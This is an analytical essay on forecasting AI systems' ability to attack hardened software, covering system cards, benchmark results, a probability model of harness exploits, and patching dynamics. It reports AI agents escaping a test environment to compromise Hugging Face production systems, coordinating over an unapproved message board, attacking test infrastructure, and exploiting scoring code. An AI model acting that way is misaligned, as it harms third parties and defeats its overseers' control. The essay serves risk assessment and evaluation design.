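Both conditions concern complete attacks on hardened targets, so a model could find thousands of bugs without meeting either. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It had placed its earlier models one level lower, at High. It assigned Astra to Critical on 1 September and confirmed the finding two days later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

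Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Its training data might have included material about those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra took control much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to go from an ordinary user to full control.

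If these accounts are accurate, an AI system has completed every stage of an attack on the kind of target sceptics had in mind. But OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, or say how much the experts helped. One browser and one operating system also don't amount to "many" systems, though the company may have unpublished evidence.

The security company Irregular gave a more restrained assessment after working with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges, but none in the most difficult category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but the testers had disabled the sandbox around web pages, so a real attack would have needed another bug. Irregular concluded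 that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The two assessments may have differed in their targets, effort or standards for "hardened". A failed test shows only that the model didn't manage an attack under those conditions, so it counts for less than a success, which proves that an attack is possible. OpenAI's system card likewise describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. But Irregular's result suggests that such attacks were still far from routine in September 2026.

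Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, but does not specify whether the mitigations were on. In the original study, all the models' runs combined solved 239 tasks, or 27 per cent, with mitigations off. If the tests are comparable, Astra alone did considerably better a few months later than all those models together.

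### What attackers have used

Outside tests in which someone asks a model to attack, attackers have used few of the vulnerabilities found with AI help. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) collected 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had used one.

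These figures mostly measure attackers' choices. A criminal who can break into a website through an old plugin has no reason to build a four-part attack on a browser, and a third of the flaws newly known to be exploited were in systems for managing websites. The list also contains only disclosed flaws, so it would leave out any that attackers had found with AI and kept secret. The figures are also early, and Garrity points out that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public.

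The low rate counts against the fear that AI-found flaws would be unusually useful to attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

### From a test into production

According to OpenAI's incident report, agents it was testing on ExploitGym in July 2026 escaped their research environment and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices and described a multi-day hack that the agents had coordinated among themselves.

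The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. They were trying to solve their test tasks, just as the hide-and-seek agents were trying to win, and in pursuing a better score they got into systems that other people depended on. For these agents, exploiting a research environment was not clearly separate from attacking production software.

It is less clear that the agents broke a hardened target. They found real vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's production systems, but passwords and keys that users had left exposed on the internet also helped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open a service through which anyone could run code. Nothing published so far shows that the affected parts had been audited and fuzzed the way V8 is. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break into ordinary production systems, but much weaker evidence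 that they can break into the best-defended ones.

OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, tried to attack it in 56 per cent of tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which is much better at building exploits, never tried. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't prove a model will behave reliably elsewhere, but the result suggests that how often agents exploit their environments is a poor guide to how well they could attack a hardened target.

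## How much an exploited environment should change a forecast

When an AI agent exploits an evaluation harness, how much a forecaster should raise the probability of a successful attack on a browser depends on how surprising the exploit was. If almost any agent would have managed it, the exploit is weak evidence about this one. A small probability model shows how large the effect can be. Nobody has measured the model's inputs, so every number in the worked example is illustrative.

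### A weak attacker and a strong one

Suppose a target has N usable bugs and an attacker finds and exploits each one with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker fails on all of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a harness has 20 usable bugs. A weak attacker with an independent 20 per cent chance of exploiting each one will exploit at least one 98.8 per cent of the time. A strong attacker with an 80 per cent chance per bug will almost always succeed. Now suppose a hardened target has three usable bugs, each much harder to exploit. If the chance per bug is 0.1 per cent for the weak attacker and 10 per cent for the strong one, their chances of success are 0.3 and 27 per cent.

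The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the attacker is strong, divided by its probability if the attacker is weak. It measures how much the result should change someone's estimate of whether the attacker is strong.

| Illustrative target | Weak attacker succeeds | Strong attacker succeeds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, 20 bugs | 98.8% | almost 100% | 1.01 |
| Hardened target, 3 bugs | 0.3% | 27% | 90 |
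| Three such layers, all of which must fall | 0.000003% | 2% | about 740,000 |

A forecaster multiplies the current odds by the ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new agent is strong, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the agent exploits the harness, the probability rises only to 10.1 per cent. If it breaks the hardened target with one layer, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent.

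A harness exploit raises the forecast for the hardened target just as little, from 2.98 per cent (10 per cent of 27 plus 90 per cent of 0.3) to 3.01 per cent.

Failure at the harness would be far more informative than success, because a strong attacker almost never fails there. Success against such an easy target is weak evidence that an agent is strong. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of hacking agents, included Metasploitable 2, a practice machine with several independent vulnerable services. Every version of the agent broke in, so the researchers could use that machine only to compare efficiency.

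Real results show the same pattern in a milder form. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks with mitigations off and GPT-5.4 solved 54, a ratio of 2.9. With mitigations on, they solved 45 and 3, a ratio of 15. Three successes are too few to estimate the second ratio precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 70, but that whole range is above 2.9, so the defended targets separated the two models better.

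### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats bugs as independent, but the bugs in one program often have a common cause. All 20 flaws in the harness might come from running the scoring code where the agent can reach it, and an agent either thinks of attacking the scorer or doesn't. In the extreme case, the 20 bugs behave like one, so the weak attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the strong one 80 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 4. After an exploit, the forecaster's probability that the attacker is strong rises from 10 to 31 per cent, and the forecast for the hardened target rises from 3.0 to 8.5 per cent. Dependence between bugs therefore strengthens the case for treating exploited simulators as a preview of attacks on hardened software.

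The example also assumes that an attacker who is strong against harnesses is strong against hardened software. If the two skills were unrelated, even an impressive harness exploit would not change the forecast for a browser. In real agents, the skills are partly related. In ExploitGym with mitigations off, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and on the browser engine V8, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 Linux kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12.

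The skills do overlap. Wang and colleagues report that the two models solved 157 and 120 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, with 91 solved by both. If one model's success had been unrelated to the other's, they would have shared only about 21 (157 × 120 ÷ 898). Some flaws are evidently easy for any capable agent, so p depends on the flaw as well as on the attacker. This is the best reason to collect separate evidence about each kind of target, because no single measure of an agent's strength applies to all of them.

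The 2 per cent figure for three layers comes from multiplying three separate chances, which is wrong if one flaw can defeat several layers. If one in ten successes against the first layer also opened the other two, the strong attacker's chance would rise to 4.5 per cent. If every success did so, it would be 27 per cent. In the FreeBSD attack, one flaw got past two protections because neither happened to cover the faulty code. People who believe that every design leaves something out can fairly object to any forecast that multiplies the chances for each layer.

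Forecasters can make a similar mistake even when the layers are separate. Someone who gives the unknown agent a 3 per cent chance against one layer might cube it and get about 1 in 38,000 for all three. But an agent that has broken the first layer is probably strong, so its chance against the second is much higher than 3 per cent. The correct figure is 10 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1 in 500, which is 75 times higher.

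Layers also make the outcome very sensitive to p. If the strong attacker's p doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its chance against three layers rises from 2 to 12 per cent, and doubling p again raises it to 48 per cent. A layered target can therefore resist several generations of models and then fall to one of the next two, so a long record of failed attacks is less reassuring than it looks.

Finally, attackers can often choose among many targets. If the strong attacker has a 2 per cent chance against each of 100 three-layered systems, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of breaching at least one is 87 per cent. A forecast that some hardened system will be breached can therefore be much higher than the forecast for a particular browser. The gap is smaller if many of the systems run the same software, because attacks on them then tend to succeed or fail together.

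A reported success is also weaker evidence if the AI tried many targets, so readers need to know how many it tried. Against 100 single-layer targets, even the weak attacker has a 26 per cent chance of breaking at least one, so a report that an AI broke "a hardened target" would have a likelihood ratio of about 4 instead of 90.

The first targets to be breached will tend to be the worst defended. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with outdated security, points out that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, and that an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. A break-in at such an organisation is poor evidence about how easily V8 can be exploited. On this point, the model's failure supports those who discount simulator exploits because nobody was guarding the code.

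### What an exploit can still reveal

When success is almost certain, the effort it took can still be informative. Suppose the attackers in the example examine the harness's bugs one at a time, and the strong attacker has an 80 per cent chance of exploiting each one while the weak attacker has a 20 per cent chance. Success on the first bug is then 4 times as likely from the strong attacker, but a first success on the fifth bug is 64 times as likely from the weak one. Researchers could make this kind of comparison from full logs of an agent's attempts, but not from a bare report of an exploit.

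The logs would also show how the agent searched. An agent that tried several routes, read the scoring code and combined two flaws has shown more ability than one that found the answers in an open folder, though each counts as one exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models exploit their tests in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed results on whether they do so more often.

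Exploits also show whether an agent will use a flaw nobody asked it to use. OpenAI tested this in November 2026 for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. The test, based on ExploitGym, included a vulnerable service outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model left that service alone in 99.93 per cent of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did so in 94.49 per cent of tests without instructions.

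The newer model was also better at exploiting the flaws it was supposed to exploit, with an ExploitGym score of 48.5 per cent against 32.1. As with Astra, ability rose while unauthorised attacks fell, here from about 5.5 to 0.07 per cent of tests. At the lower rate, 1,000 independent runs would still have an even chance of including at least one unauthorised attack. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the model might behave differently outside a test.

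Tests of single agents may also miss what a group will do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. A model's willingness to attack matters mainly for accidents of this sort, because a criminal who wants to attack a bank will tell the model to do it.

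An exploit can also alert defenders to a kind of flaw that people overlook. Box riding in the hide-and-seek game combined grabbing an object with pushing oneself along, and each feature worked as the designers intended. Several of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla published were similar. One had been in the code for captions on web forms for 15 years. It appeared only when a test combined unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, including the limit on how deeply functions can call one another and the process that clears unused memory. Another test sent the browser thousands of certificate fingerprints so that copying them took long enough for a second operation to interfere.

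People who test components one by one tend to miss such combinations. An exploit in a simulator can therefore suggest where to look for such flaws in hardened code, but not how many there are.

### Testing one agent against graded targets

The most useful experiment would give the same agents the same budget to attack a series of targets hardened to different degrees. Ideally, several of the targets would be versions of one program: the original, one after a round of repairs, one with mitigations switched on, one inside a sandbox, and one with a defender watching for intruders. Differences in success between these versions would then come from the hardening, not from the program's size or purpose. Running one series on a simulator and another on a browser engine would show whether the pattern holds for both.

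The researchers would need agents of different strengths, because a likelihood ratio compares at least two. They would also need to plant bugs in every version, as in a like-for-like comparison of bug counts, to estimate p and N. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, one AI system found 77 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That puts p at about 0.77 for finding such bugs, though not for exploiting them.

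Each target in a hacking test should have several flaws and several ways in. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) criticises such tests because they often contain only one relevant vulnerability, which leaves out the attacker's decision about where to focus.

Reporting failures and their causes matters as much as reporting successes, because a model can fail for reasons that don't show the target was secure, as happened in ExploitGym. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, partly because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of its tasks.

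Detecting rare successes also takes many attempts. If an agent fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, ten times the weak attacker's chance against the hardened target in the worked example.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment, but three studies in 2026 kept the attacker the same and strengthened the target. In the table, the first study's figures are for Claude Opus 5 with the scoring code, and the second study's are for Mythos Preview.

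| Study | What the researchers strengthened | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Scoring code of 102 programming tasks | 99.3% of attempts | 63.1% of attempts |
| Wang and colleagues (ExploitGym) | Mitigations around 898 known flaws | 157 tasks | 45 tasks |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Two simulated networks, by adding an AI defender | 100% of hidden flags | none |

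The third study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), used cyber ranges, simulated company networks for practising attacks. One AI agent had to break into the machines and collect hidden flags while another secured the network and watched for intruders. The table shows results for networks of 6 and 30 machines, using the best of three ways of deploying the defender. On a more complex business network, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45 per cent.

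The outcome depended on the defender's skill, which a test of attacking ability wouldn't predict. A smaller model, alias2-mini, collected no flags as an attacker on the simpler networks, yet defended them as well as Opus 4.6. On the business network, it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

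Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the harder networks, so it would be valuable for others to repeat the study independently. Still, the study covers something most tests omit. For example, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that its own cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

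The results of these studies can't be placed on one scale, because each study used different attackers, budgets and definitions of success. ExploitGym comes closest to testing hardened software, but its agents didn't have to find the bug. Zeng and colleagues used the same attackers at every stage of repair and didn't tell them what earlier attackers had tried, but they tested only harnesses.

The full experiment could distinguish between the three views. If the agents that do best on unprotected versions also do best on the hardened ones, exploits of easy targets help predict success against hardened ones. If every agent's success rate falls to nearly zero after modest hardening, the easy exploits mostly reflected the lack of a defence. If the agents' ranking changes from one kind of target to the next, forecasters will need separate evidence for each kind.

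### Repair against better models

Any such measurement will go out of date as defenders repair their code and models improve. If a target has N usable bugs and a model has a small chance p of exploiting each one, the chance of a successful attack is roughly N × p, so halving N cancels out a doubling of p. The target gets safer over time only if repairs reduce N faster than p rises.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel suggests how quickly p can rise. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced just over 1,700 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 exploits with the same testing system. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands* reports that these exploits could give an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need an account on it. If the two models worked on the same vulnerabilities,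 which neither article makes clear, maintainers would have to fix 82 per cent of the 948 to bring GPT-6 Cyber's total down to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In Firefox, the same model found 81 new vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said it found them "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". Mythos Preview had found 180 of that severity in the spring. The drop could mean that fewer such bugs remain, but nobody has published how much searching went into each total. OpenAI also found that 30 known Firefox flaws were more serious than previously reported, so some bugs that defenders had judged minor may have been usable in attacks.

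Who gets a better model first can matter more than the total number of bugs. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a program has 100 bugs, and that this year's model can find 30 of them while next year's can find those and 30 more. If the developers fix everything this year's model finds, an attacker with next year's model can still find 30 bugs, as many as an attacker with this year's model could find before the repairs. If the developers get next year's model first and fix the bugs it finds in time, that attacker has none left to use. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, which gives defenders this kind of head start as long as attackers lack a comparable model.

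Finding a bug doesn't remove it, however. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue. They arrive over time, wait for a limited supply of people and machines to fix them, and leave when someone patches them. The number of attackers targeting each one can also grow. Discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks in this model, so defenders need enough capacity for both. In the DARPA contest, AI patched 61 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities after finding 77 per cent, which left about a fifth of its discoveries unrepaired.

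It isn't clear that AI is better at repair than at attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in 23 contests in which each side defended its own system and tried to break into the other's. Defenders patched successfully in 54.3 per cent of cases and attackers gained access in 28.3 per cent, but the defenders' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for operational constraints.

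The most hopeful report so far comes from BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that includes the eBPF verifier. On 8 November 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, passed on a claim by BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, that fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that the announcement gave no counts and that Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point. It suggests BPF may be ahead because its developers were early to adopt AI review, which catches bugs before anyone can report them.

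Even if the claim is right, it describes a shrinking backlog of known bugs, not the number still undiscovered. The verifier bugs that Anthropic reported a month later suggest that many may still have been undiscovered, although some of the bugs it reported may already have been under repair.

Public vulnerability counts are a poor measure of how far the supply of bugs has been depleted. ITPro cites Google figures from October showing that monthly disclosures had more than doubled since January, and that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploited followed a similar trend. Disclosures can rise because people search better, because there are more new bugs, or because the counting method changes. Mozilla, for example, no longer groups the memory-safety bugs its own staff find and now publishes a separate entry for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter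 2026 Q3*). This will raise Firefox's published total even if the browser has no more bugs than before.

Repeating the graded experiment every year would give a clearer answer. If an agent keeps finding the same share of planted bugs but fewer real ones, the real ones are running out. If it finds more of both, better searching explains at least part of the increase.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the rate at which people discover vulnerabilities is consistent with an infinite supply, though the true supply is probably finite. It predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders if AI makes undiscovered vulnerabilities plentiful, but that provably secure software could reverse this. In the formula, a valid proof sets N to zero for the bugs it rules out, so a higher p doesn't help the attacker there.
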